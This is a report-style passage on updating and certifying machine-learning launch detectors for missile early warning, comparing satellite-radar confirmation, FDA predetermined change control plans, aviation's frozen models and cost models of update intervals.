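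The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a device for consulting his military advisers, for the first time. The alert ended after about ten minutes, when the rocket was near the top of its flight. The Oko satellites continuously covered the American missile fields and must have shown no launches there.

Russia's older satellites could not detect launches from submarines, the threat the radars had reported. Forden and his colleagues concluded that Russian leaders could not reliably rule out a Trident attack. Podvig's satellite records make the gap in Atlantic coverage less certain, because two newer satellites, in orbit since 1992, could detect launches there. However, the military reportedly did not accept that system until 1996, and it isn't known whether anybody used its data on the day of the radar warning.

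Accounts also conflict over the advance notice and the danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Norway's message never reached the warning crews. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), which published the letter, says officials may have registered it but nobody noticed that this rocket would be much larger. Forden wrote that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but found that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. Since the satellites showed no attack from the missile fields, "poised" is probably too strong. Russia has not released its official record.

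### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose satellites and radars each raise ten serious false alarms a year, at random and independently. Officers count two alarms as confirming each other if they come within 15 minutes, in either order. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the yearly rates and $\tau$ is the 15 minutes expressed in years, joint false alarms occur at a rate of

$$2\lambda_1\lambda_2\tau = 2 \times 10 \times 10 \times \frac{15}{525{,}600} \approx 0.0057 \text{ a year}$$

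or about once in 175 years. The real figure for independent errors would be lower still, because the two reports would also have to agree on place and direction.

If 1 per cent of the satellites' false alarms have a cause that also triggers the radars, this adds $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$ joint alarms a year, or about one every ten years. Shared causes would then produce nearly all the joint alarms. They would still produce half if they caused only one in 1,750 of the satellites' false alarms.

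Suppose an outdated satellite detector catches 70 per cent of launches of a new missile and the radars catch 99 per cent. If the misses are independent, the chance that both sensors report a launch is $0.70 \times 0.99 = 69$ per cent, and the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.30 \times 0.01 = 99.7$ per cent.

| Evidence required | Launches of the new missile caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
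| Satellites alone | 70% | 10 a year |
| Radars alone | 99% | 10 a year |
| Both | 69% | 1 in 175 years |
| Either | 99.7% | 20 a year |

Requiring both sensors to confirm a launch protects very well against a bad update that causes false alarms, but makes the system slightly worse at catching the new missile than the outdated satellite detector alone. Accepting an alarm from either sensor lets through every false alarm that a bad update causes, but catches almost all the launches that the outdated detector misses. The radar detects those launches only at about minute 15, so leaders lose the 13 minutes that a good satellite detector would have given them.

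Warning centres can combine the two rules by using them for different decisions. A report from either sensor can bring the duty officers together, while only a confirmed report leads to steps that would be dangerous in a false alarm. NORAD's graded conferences in 1979 and 1980 worked roughly like this. In a large attack with several types of missile, an outdated detector would probably still report the older types, so leaders would be warned but given too low a count. The risk of missing an attack entirely is greatest when the attack is small and uses only the new missile.

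### What makes the two sensors fail together

A harmless rocket is the most obvious shared cause of false alarms in satellite and radar systems. Because it has a hot plume and a solid body, both sensors can correctly detect it and both detectors can misclassify it as a missile. Confirmation is a strong defence against sun glints and failed chips, but much weaker against a research rocket that looks like a missile. In 1995 the satellites helped because they were watching for a different part of the supposed attack.

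Shared training data can have the same effect. If intelligence analysts misjudge a new missile's motor, engineers might train the satellite detector on the wrong brightness curve and the radar detector on the wrong speed. In the example above, the radars missed 1 per cent of the launches that the satellites missed. If a shared mistake raised that to 10 per cent, 3 per cent of all launches would go undetected by both sensors, instead of 0.3 per cent. Having separate teams train the detectors would not prevent this if they worked from the same intelligence estimate.

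A shared update could also put the same fault into both detectors, for instance through a common library of missile types. A fault in the software that combines their reports is as dangerous, because it can corrupt good data from both. A failing chip at NORAD had a similar effect in June 1980, downstream of every sensor. American regional and strategic warning share satellites, so two reports that look independent, one through each channel, may rest on the same satellite's evidence. And if a satellite report makes a radar lower its detection threshold in the direction of the supposed missile, the radar's agreement is weaker confirmation.

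Some missiles may evade both sensors. Russia and China are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that American ground radars cannot track in time to give warning, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022). Requiring radar confirmation of such a missile could delay a confirmed warning until shortly before impact. Satellites might still detect the launch, but GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver* says newer missiles are also harder to track from space than older ones, which were bright and predictable.

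Both sensors also have to be working and covering the right area. A fire at the Russian control station in May 2001 left the country without warning satellites for almost four months. Under the 2011 American instruction that Hayes analysed, a sensor system rates "green" if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, so a system could be rated green while up to a quarter of the area had no second sensor.

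### Updating one sensor at a time

Confirmation could allow faster updates if engineers changed the software on only one kind of sensor at a time. The radars would keep their certified baseline while the satellites ran a new detector, so a fault in the new software would not spread to the radars. If a bad update multiplied one sensor's false alarms by ten, joint false alarms from independent errors would rise from one every 175 years to one every 17.5 years. If both sensors received equally bad updates, there would be one every 21 months.

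Requiring radar confirmation appears to reduce test time enormously. Engineers would need 300 years without a false alarm to show that a single detector raises fewer than one a century. If independent radars raise ten false alarms a year, the satellites can raise up to 17.5 a year and the joint rate will still be below one a century. Engineers can show that the satellites are within that limit after two months without a false alarm, or after about a year of testing if the detector really does raise ten a year.

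Most of that saving depends on the assumption of independence, which is very hard to test. Shared causes must account for fewer than one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms if they are to produce less than one joint alarm a century. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 false alarms with no match on the radars, which at ten a year is again 300 years. Engineers could collect alarms faster by running copies of both detectors in shadow mode with lower thresholds and counting how often their minor errors coincide. This would expose common causes of minor errors, but serious errors might have different causes.

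The case for shorter testing is strongest for the radars, because crews can immediately check a radar alarm against the satellites. It is weaker for the satellites, because crews may have to wait a quarter of an hour for radar data to show that a satellite alarm is false. But leaders lose the most time when the satellite detector is outdated.

Engineers could also stagger updates by site. The United States has seven warning radars, so a new version could run at one of them first. Hayes also describes two fixed satellite ground stations that could operate in parallel, with only one designated prime. The backup could run the new software while the prime station kept the old version, as long as the backup's reports stayed off the live network. But if the prime station failed, crews would have to rely on the less proven version unless the backup could quickly reload the old software.

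Updating the satellite and radar software in turn also slows the updates. If each new version needs a year's trial and only one kind of sensor can be in trial at a time, each gets an update every two years. Between updates, the satellite software may identify a new type of missile that the radar software can't. If officers required both sensors to agree on the type, they would lose the benefit of the newer detector. It would be better to let a radar confirm that an object is on the predicted path, whatever type its software assigns.

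### Acting on one sensor in a crisis

A second sensor protects against a faulty detector only if leaders wait for its confirmation. They might not, because early warning exists partly so that they can launch land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. The National Security Archive (2019) describes decades of criticism of this option from inside the US government. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both objected to it or to the high alert it requires, but neither changed the posture as president.

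A crisis also makes an alarm from one sensor more believable. Suppose the satellites raise a convincing false alarm of a large attack once in ten years, or one day in 3,650. If leaders think the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 in 275 chance of being real. In a crisis they might put the daily chance of attack at one in 1,000, and the same alarm would then be almost 80 per cent likely to be real. Leaders would have much more reason to act without waiting for the radars, even though the detector had not changed.

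Hayes notes that American crews who send out regional warnings normally have to take two separate actions to release a report, to prevent accidents, but that the site commander may allow a single action in a crisis or war. Some peacetime safeguards may therefore be missing when a new detector raises its first serious false alarm. This isn't evidence that strategic crews would relax theirs, because regional warning tolerates more false reports.

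Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, gives a reason to worry less, at least about Russia. He argues that Soviet commanders never relied on launching on warning. They expected to have hours or days of rising tension to make their forces harder to destroy, and their early warning system had too many gaps to support an immediate response. Russia had two working warning satellites when he wrote, but it has since built new satellites and radars, so its commanders may now trust their warnings more.

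The pressure to act on one sensor therefore depends on policy as well as flight times. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that a country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack has less need to launch its land-based missiles on an unconfirmed report. If its leaders are committed to waiting for confirmation, engineers have a better case for updating one sensor quickly. Without that commitment, the satellite detector needs nearly as much testing as it would if no radar could check its reports. A programme office could also stop introducing new software versions when tension rises and have crews return to a proven one, unless only the new version recognises a missile the other side might use.

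## Pre-approved changes in medical devices and frozen models in aviation

The Space Force normally makes a separate acceptance decision for each change that improves a detector, and no public rule seems to let officials approve a series of retrained versions in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can do this by approving a manufacturer's plan for future changes together with the device. European aviation authorities have started more cautiously, with models that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, so the version in use is exactly the version approved.

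The FDA approves a procedure for making new versions, while aviation authorities approve a single version. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that tests of one trained model do not show how the next model from the same training recipe will behave. A change plan therefore has to include tests good enough to catch a bad version.

### What a change plan contains

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what manufacturers of AI devices should include in these plans. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. It also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that uses an authorized plan must follow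 that plan.

A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them, and whether people or software will carry them out.
2. A protocol for each change. This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. An impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and possible harms of each change, and of all the changes together.

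For each new version, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change and that its engineers followed the protocol. If both are true, it can release the version without a new application. Otherwise, it will probably need to submit one, and selling the device without doing so could lead to seizure or an injunction. If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release it.

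In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software that closely resembles a warning detector sounds an alarm when a patient in an intensive care unit becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) within a fixed margin of the original's. The plan lets the manufacturer release a version that meets both conditions. If the retrained model turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer can't market that ability without a new application, because the plan contained no test for it.

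The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version of a device with both the original and the previous version. If engineers compared it only with the previous version, and each update were allowed to lose up to $\delta$ points of sensitivity, then $k$ updates could lose $k\delta$ points without failing a test. For example, ten updates that each lost one point would lower sensitivity by ten points.

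The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will hide test data from its developers, how it will stop them from learning about the data through repeated tests, and when it would go back to an older version.

### A lung scan model and its successor

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorized version 1 in 2024, along with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe how version 2 performed under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Some of them work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA.

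IMVARIA went well beyond retraining. Version 2 combines the original network with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. The FDA's guidance allows limited new inputs of this kind and gives age as an example.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data they had kept out of training. Under the plan, version 2 passed if the confidence intervals for its changes in sensitivity and specificity both lay entirely above −10 percentage points. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears.

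| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Lower end of the interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | −1.2 points |
| Patients without it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | −0.5 points |

Version 2 passed easily, although the improvements were small enough to be due to chance. The two versions agreed on 96.7 per cent of patients, so they differed on ten. Since version 2 got six more patients right overall, it must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. The published criteria limit the average loss but not the number of new errors.

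Two newly wrong cases in 300 is a good result for a tool that doctors use alongside other evidence. But a 10-point margin would be much too loose for missile warning. With enough test data, a detector that catches 98 per cent of launches could drop to just above 88 per cent and still pass.

The researchers had also used these 300 patients to test version 1 before its authorization. Reusing them made the comparison more precise and saved the cost of a new clinical study, but a model could keep passing tests on the same 300 people while patients elsewhere changed. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that an improvement like this could have taken years to reach patients under the earlier rules. They give no timeline for version 2, so it is hard to tell how much time the plan saved.

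### Few devices have plans, and the guidance sets no numbers

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4 per cent) had such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the plans included a list of changes and 83 per cent a protocol, but only 72 per cent reported all four elements the researchers looked for. These figures measure how much manufacturers disclosed, not whether the tests were strict.

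Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent) in 2024 alone. Carvalho et al. (2025) counted only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024, which fits the lower figure better. By any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA still reaffirmed plans as its preferred way to manage changes when it refused to exempt some radiology software from review.

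The European Union's AI Act similarly lets a provider define later changes at the first assessment and then make them without a new one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give.

A plan's protection depends on the numbers in it, which the FDA leaves to the manufacturer and its reviewers. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, criticise both the American and the European rules for not specifying what results should trigger an update or a return to an older version. They built software to make these decisions and tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software tests every retrained model on the same 4,067 patients and applies both a fixed minimum and a limit on how far the model may fall below the original. One retrained model had a sensitivity of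 70.2 per cent, which was above the minimum of 66 per cent but 2.1 points below the original. The software sent it to human reviewers because the limit was 1.5 points.

The same software separately checks whether the model already in use is still safe. In one trial with badly corrupted data, it rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the old one. A warning programme needs both checks, because rejecting a retrained detector leaves the old one in use, and the old one may be outdated.

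Afdideh and colleagues also tested how well the software detects a change in incoming data. With 500 or more patients in a batch, it identified every batch from a different hospital and raised no false alarms, but it was much less reliable with 25. A new missile with three test flights would give this kind of monitor very little data.

### Why aviation began with frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without people. A missile detector that only informs its crew would fall into Level 1, which covers help with gathering information, analysing it and making decisions. The concept paper starts with models that engineers train offline, on stored data, and freeze before approval. It postpones guidance on models that keep learning in service.

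Aviation engineers normally trace each line of code back to a written requirement and then test it. They can't trace a neural network's weights this way, because nobody writes them from requirements. More of the evidence for certification has to come from the training data and from tests of the finished model, and those tests apply only to the version tested. If the model kept learning in service, two aircraft of the same type could soon behave differently, and accident investigators might be unable to recreate the version that had been flying.

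A frozen network can give fully repeatable results, so freezing a model lets the approval process treat it more like ordinary software. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the committee writing the joint industry standard, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but this is truer of training than of a finished model.

Freezing models also causes fairly few problems in aviation, because runways and weather change slowly and no adversary is manipulating them to deceive the model. The FDA is more flexible and will consider plans for models that update themselves, though it prefers limits on how far they can change. But manufacturers generally lock medical models after authorization too, according to Afdideh and colleagues.

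Europe's aviation rules for AI are still unfinished. In late 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). A joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, 2025, *Open Consultation for ED-324*). Slides from the two organizations that month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's page had listed 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the standard or EASA's second proposal has appeared since.

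### Operating limits and retraining in aviation

A frozen model is approved only for stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a camera system that finds runways, these might include distance, angle of approach, light and rainfall. Engineers have to collect data and test the model across the whole domain, which quickly becomes difficult as conditions are added. Ten conditions with five levels each make nearly ten million combinations.

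In flight, a monitor can check that each condition is within its limits and that the image resembles the training data. If either check fails, the system can warn the pilots and withdraw its output.

For a warning satellite, the domain could cover the sun's angle, the viewing angle, the sensor's temperature and the number of plumes in view. But a new missile launched in clear weather would pass all these checks. A measure of how unfamiliar the track looks might flag the missile, but it would also flag unusual fires. Since a warning detector can't safely withhold a report, it would have to send any flagged report with a note that the conditions were outside those tested.

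When engineers retrain an aviation model, they have a new version to approve. They would have to show again that:

- the training data cover the domain and have correct labels
- the model performs well enough on data held back from training
- small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output
- the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained
- the monitor still recognises unfamiliar inputs, since its idea of "familiar" came from the old training data

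They can reuse evidence about parts that haven't changed, such as the camera. European rules already let approved companies sign off minor design changes themselves, but retraining a model that affects safety would probably count as a major change. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes continuing assurance throughout a system's life, which could bring aviation closer to the FDA's approach.

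### A change plan for a warning detector

A warning programme could combine the two approaches. Each detector would stay frozen in service, as in aviation, and officials would approve one narrow kind of retraining in advance, as the FDA does. This would need new Space Force rules or a generous reading of the current ones. It would not be possible for nuclear critical software, because an independent team has to check each release.

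Officials would have to approve the addition of a missile that nobody has seen yet. In one FDA example of how to do this, a manufacturer plans to extend its skin lesion software to more smartphones, and the plan gives minimum camera specifications instead of naming models. A warning programme could similarly define a range of burn times and brightness, and use its plan only for missiles within that range.

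All the details and numbers in this example are invented.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add one land-based ballistic missile whose burn time and brightness fall within the plan's ranges |
| Must stay the same | Satellites, inputs, image processing, network architecture, threshold and message format |
| Training data | The full archive, approved simulations and real flights of the new missile |
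| Fixed test sets | 200 launches of each older missile, a million harmless events and several simulated mass attacks, all held by an outside team |
| Older missiles | At most two newly missed launches per type, compared with both the original and the latest detector |
| Most attack-like launches | None newly missed |
| Harmless events | No more false alarms in total, and at most five new ones |
| New missile | Detects one real flight that the developers never saw, and 98 per cent of simulated launches |
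| Attempts | Two per update |
| Release | A shadow run and a trial period, with the old version ready to return |
| Expiry | After three updates or two years |

Newly wrong cases have their own limits because a good average can hide them, as with Fibresolve. But 200 recordings per missile are too few to support a very strict standard. If the new detector misses two that the old one caught, its true rate of such misses for that missile could still be about 3 per cent, and even if it misses none, the rate could be 1.5 per cent.

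The limit on attempts keeps engineers from training many versions until one passes by luck. The outside team should tell the developers only whether a version passed and replace some of the recordings when the plan expires.

The programme would go back to a full review if:

- the missile falls outside the plan's ranges, or detecting it requires a change to anything that must stay the same
- analysts change the way they label launches
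- a version fails twice
- an updated detector causes a serious false alarm or misses a launch that another sensor confirms
- intelligence suggests that a country has disguised its test flights

The rule on labels follows another of the FDA's examples. In it, a manufacturer makes a change to ventilator software that its plan listed, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so the manufacturer needs a new application.

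This plan would work best for missiles that resemble older ones. If officials had based the ranges on North Korea's liquid-fuelled missiles, an update for the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 might well have fallen outside them and needed full review. Wider ranges would have covered it, but officials would then have approved in advance changes they knew much less about.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

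Device manufacturers can learn from a product's use on patients and recall it if it is faulty. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices, of which 60 had a total of 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Use on patients evidently exposed faults that the FDA's review had not. A warning programme would also discover false alarms through use, but it can learn about missed detections only from test launches, because it has no attacks to learn from.

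Medicine's advantage is smaller than it looks. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviews every AI device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. Afdideh and colleagues write that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a model's gradual decline, because such a decline is not a reportable event. A warning programme that checks its satellites against radar may get better feedback on ordinary test launches than many manufacturers get on their devices.

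A harder problem is that other countries can adapt to the detector, whereas a lung disease does not adapt to evade a scanner. A country that learned the plan's ranges could build a missile just outside them, knowing that the update would take longer. It could also test its missiles with a brighter-burning motor than it would use in war, so that engineers trained the detector on the wrong signature. The programme would therefore have to keep its plan secret, whereas the FDA wants manufacturers to publish a summary of theirs. Outside experts could not then criticise a weak plan.

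A warning system may also have only one chance to be right. The FDA can weigh benefits and harms across thousands of patients, so a few newly wrong diagnoses may be acceptable if many others improve. A single missed attack can't be averaged out in this way. But keeping the old detector is a gamble on the same single event. Suppose an update cuts the miss rate for a new missile from 30 to 15 per cent and raises it by one point for all the older ones. If $p$ is the chance that an attack would use only the new missile, and it would otherwise use only older ones, the update reduces the overall chance of a miss when

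$$15p > 1 - p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{16}$$

The FDA can estimate the equivalent of $p$ from how common a disease is. For an attack that has never happened, officials would have to estimate $p$ from intelligence about the other country's plans, and their estimate could change after they approved the change plan but before engineers used it.

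## Comparing the update models

A warning programme must decide how often to release a new detector and how long to test each version. In a simple model, shortening the update lag often helps more than making each release cheaper, but the opposite is true if a faulty release could be disastrous. The model's numbers are all illustrative.

### A model of interval and lag

Suppose engineers release a detector every $T$ months, and each version enters service $L$ months after they freeze its training data. The data are $L$ months old on the first day of use and $L + T$ months old on the last, so their average age is $L + T/2$. If harm grows by $a$ for each month of age, and each release costs $K$ in certification effort and expected harm from faults, the average monthly cost is

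$$C = \frac{K}{T} + a\left(L + \frac{T}{2}\right)$$

This is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{a}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C = aL + \sqrt{2aK}$$

With $a = 1$, $K = 18$ and $L = 12$ months, the best interval is six months and the monthly cost is 18 units, 12 of which come from the lag.

| Change (illustrative) | Best interval (months) | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 |
| Halve the lag | 6 | 12 |
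| Halve the cost per release | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| Halve both | 4.2 | 10.2 |

Halving the lag saves 6 units, the same as making releases free, while halving the cost per release saves only about 1.8. The exact interval matters less, since releasing every three or twelve months raises the total only from 18 to 19.5.

The model assumes that testers can work on several versions at once. If they can test only one at a time, the interval between releases can't be shorter than the lag. The programme then releases once a year at a monthly cost of 19.5, and halving the lag saves 7.5.

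It also assumes that the harm from a fault comes soon after release, before anyone corrects it. If a fault instead persists until the next version, the harm it does is proportional to its time in service. Releasing more often doesn't increase that kind of harm, because each version replaces the last one's faults with its own.

Public dates give a rough idea of how old the training data would be in practice. SBIRS Block 20 took almost nine months from first test to acceptance, and Space Operations Command accepted its two FORGE deliveries about 17 months apart. A detector released at that pace with that lag would have training data about 17 months old on average, and the lag would account for about half of that.

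### When cheaper releases help more

Halving the lag saves $aL/2$. Halving the cost per release saves about $0.29\sqrt{2aK}$, which is the larger saving when

$$L < 0.59\sqrt{\frac{2K}{a}}$$

In the example, this means a lag below about three and a half months. Electronic warfare centres, which can send out an urgent threat file within days, probably gain more from cheaper releases. With a 12-month lag, cheaper releases would help more only if $K$ exceeded about 210.

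Cutting the lag can also raise $K$ if engineers do it by skipping tests. In the example, halving the lag is still worthwhile unless the cost per release rises from 18 to more than 72. Skipping a test that catches serious false alarms could easily raise it that much.

It is safer to cut time when nobody is learning anything new. DefenseScoop's *Space Force using 'integrated test teams' to speed up capability delivery* (2026) reports that the Space Force is combining developmental and operational testing for some new systems, using teams of acquisition officers, testers and operators. Block 20's operational tests began 124 days after its developmental tests. Running both together could have saved up to four months, though operational testers need software that already mostly works. The US Air Force similarly recommends that independent checkers of nuclear weapon software report several times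 during their work so that officials can start reviewing early. It also recommends that programme offices speed up regression testing by adding resources instead of dropping tests.

### Waiting helps only if it produces evidence

Administrators of ordinary computers face a similar choice with security patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised installing a patch once the expected cost of a break-in exceeds that of a bad patch. They examined 112 patches, 20 of which vendors later revised or withdrew. The median time before anyone announced a problem was 17.5 days, but one announcement took 500 days. The researchers suggested waiting 10 or 30 days before installing a patch. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a related calculation for vendors and also finds that earlier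 is not always better.

Waiting works for an administrator because other people install the patch first and find its faults. Beattie and colleagues admit that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. A warning programme has no earlier users to learn from, so leaving a finished detector unused for a month doesn't make it any safer.

Shadow running makes the wait useful. If a run of $x$ months lowers the cost per release from $K$ to $K'$ by catching faults, it pays when

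$$ax < \sqrt{2aK} - \sqrt{2aK'}$$

In the example, a three-month run is worthwhile only if it cuts the cost per release, $K$, from 18 to below 4.5. A six-month run can't be worthwhile, because it adds 6 units and even perfect releases would save only 6. If $K$ were 200, a year-long run would be worthwhile if it cut $K$ to below 32.

To find out which model is better, analysts need to label only the recordings in a shadow run on which the two models disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out that recordings on which the models agree contribute nothing to the difference in their error rates. In the earlier example of 10,000 recordings, analysts would have to label at most 270.

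Simulations by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams suggest that military organisations should usually patch their networks as soon as patches arrive, because they are less sensitive to cost than financial firms. This recommendation doesn't apply to warning detectors, where a bad release would mostly create danger rather than expense.

### If new missiles appear suddenly

Harm can also grow unevenly. Suppose a new missile appears every 24 months on average and adds 24 units of harm a month until a detector trained on it enters service. With scheduled releases, the next data freeze comes an average of $T/2$ after the missile appears, and the release follows $L$ later, so the average harm is the same as before.

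Engineers can reduce the monthly total from 18 to 12.75 by starting a release whenever a new missile appears. Releases then contribute $18/24 = 0.75$ a month and lag contributes 12. This assumes that engineers recognise the new missile at once and have enough recordings to train on.

Choosing what should trigger retraining is hard. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) found that methods that respond to every detected shift in the data retrain far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method instead forecasts how the current and future models will perform. It learns from a record of earlier models, typically 10 to 20, but a warning programme may not have that many comparable versions.

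A trigger can also be too insensitive. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) would require recertification when the data distribution changes by more than 30 per cent. Three flights of a new missile would change it by far less. A warning programme should therefore respond to intelligence about a new missile, even if the overall data have changed little.

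*Towards Optimal Tradeoff Between Data Freshness and Update Cost in Information-update Systems* (Liu, Li et al., 2022) proves that the best policy in its model is to update once the data reach a certain age. But the server in that model can wait for a user's request and then fetch new data before replying. For a warning detector, the equivalent of a request is a launch, and an update would have to start months before the launch to be ready in time.

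Combining a trigger with a maximum interval would probably be best. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* found that some policies based on a single measure, such as elapsed time or severity, are never optimal.

### If one false alarm could be catastrophic

The best interval depends only on the ratio of $K$ to $a$. If a false alarm and a missed attack were both a million times worse than in the example, the best interval would still be six months. The severity of false alarms is therefore not enough on its own to justify rare updates.

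But a false alarm could do more harm than an outdated satellite detector, because it could start a war that would not otherwise have happened. An outdated detector usually delays the warning of an attack already under way by some minutes, since the radars should still detect the missiles. This suggests a high $K$ relative to $a$, although a country that knew about a blind spot might be more tempted to exploit it.

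If $K$ were 1,800 instead of 18, the best interval would be 60 months and the monthly cost would be 72. Halving the lag would still save 6, but halving the cost per release would save almost 18. A programme in this position should spend more time looking for faults, even though its data would get older.

Officials may prefer to limit the yearly chance that an update causes a disaster, rather than average over an event that could happen only once. If each release has a chance $p$ of causing a disaster and the yearly limit is $P$, releases must be at least $p/P$ years apart. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 and a risk of 1 in 200,000 per release, officials could allow two releases a year. If tests could show only that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, officials could allow one release every ten years. A 72-hour trial with no false alarms rules out only false alarm rates above about one a day, which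 is far too weak to support either risk figure.

A frozen detector still carries this risk, because old software can mistake a new harmless rocket for a missile, as in 1995. Therefore, $a$ also includes the risk of a catastrophic false alarm.

### Six update models compared

| Update model | Effect on lag | Fault risk | Evidence needed | Supporting case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
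| Frozen baseline | No new versions, so the data age without limit | No new faults, but old ones remain | The original approval | Oko's false alarm came about a year after full acceptance | Misses new missiles and mistakes new harmless rockets for missiles |
| Periodic full recertification | Long, almost nine months from first test to acceptance for Block 20 | Low for each release | A complete set of tests each time | Independent checks of nuclear weapon software | Long tests may still lack data on the new missile |
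| Separate threat files | Short, from days to about three months in electronic warfare | Labels can change only to the new type | Replay to find what the new entry captures | F-35 threat data reached a squadron while the program was stuck in testing | Fails if the fixed program can't distinguish the new missile |
| Staged deployment after shadow running | Adds weeks to years | Lower, because live data expose some faults first | A live run with pass marks set in advance | A silent trial exposed a kidney model that no longer worked | Few live launches of the new missile |
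| Pre-approved change plan | Removes the wait for a new approval but not the tests | Depends on the plan's limits | Fixed test sets with limits for each missile type | Fibresolve's second version passed under its plan | Very different missiles fall outside the plan |
| Continuous delivery outside a partition | Potentially days or weeks | Low for the protected software, with frequent small risks outside it | A review of the partition and automated tests of every release | The Air Force allows it around nuclear critical software | Automated tests reveal little about a missile with three recorded flights |

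Separate threat files look best when the fixed program can already distinguish the new missile from others. The Air Force's manual on nuclear weapon software appears to waive another independent technical evaluation in a similar, limited case, when engineers update certain test equipment only by changing the constants that set a test's limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly suggests that a component may need only local checks if its interface contract hasn't changed. For a detector, that contract would have to cover how often it reports launches as well as its message format.

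*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports that an update can look small on average while completely changing the results for one group of cases, so change plans need limits for each missile type. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes keeping the old model unless there is good evidence that no predefined group has become worse by more than a set tolerance. Finding no statistically significant loss is not enough. For example, if the old detector catches all three recorded flights of a rare missile and the new one catches only one, the loss is not statistically significant, because when two equally good detectors disagree on two launches, both disagreements favour the old one a quarter of the time.

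Engineers might also certify a range of weights in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes how to calculate a region where every set of weights meets a chosen standard, and how to keep each update inside it. This could greatly reduce retesting on older missiles. But the region may be too small to contain any detector that recognises the new missile, and the guarantee covers only the chosen standard.

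The rules for continuous delivery may have changed. In June 2025, the Air Force was rewriting its software manual and expected to publish the new edition that year, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). It is unclear whether that edition has appeared.

### Combining the models

A programme could use a threat file for the missiles that the file can handle and retrain occasionally for the rest. Suppose a threat file update costs 2 units and has a one-month lag, while retraining still costs 18 and has a 12-month lag. The benefit depends on the share of harm from ageing that the threat file can remove.

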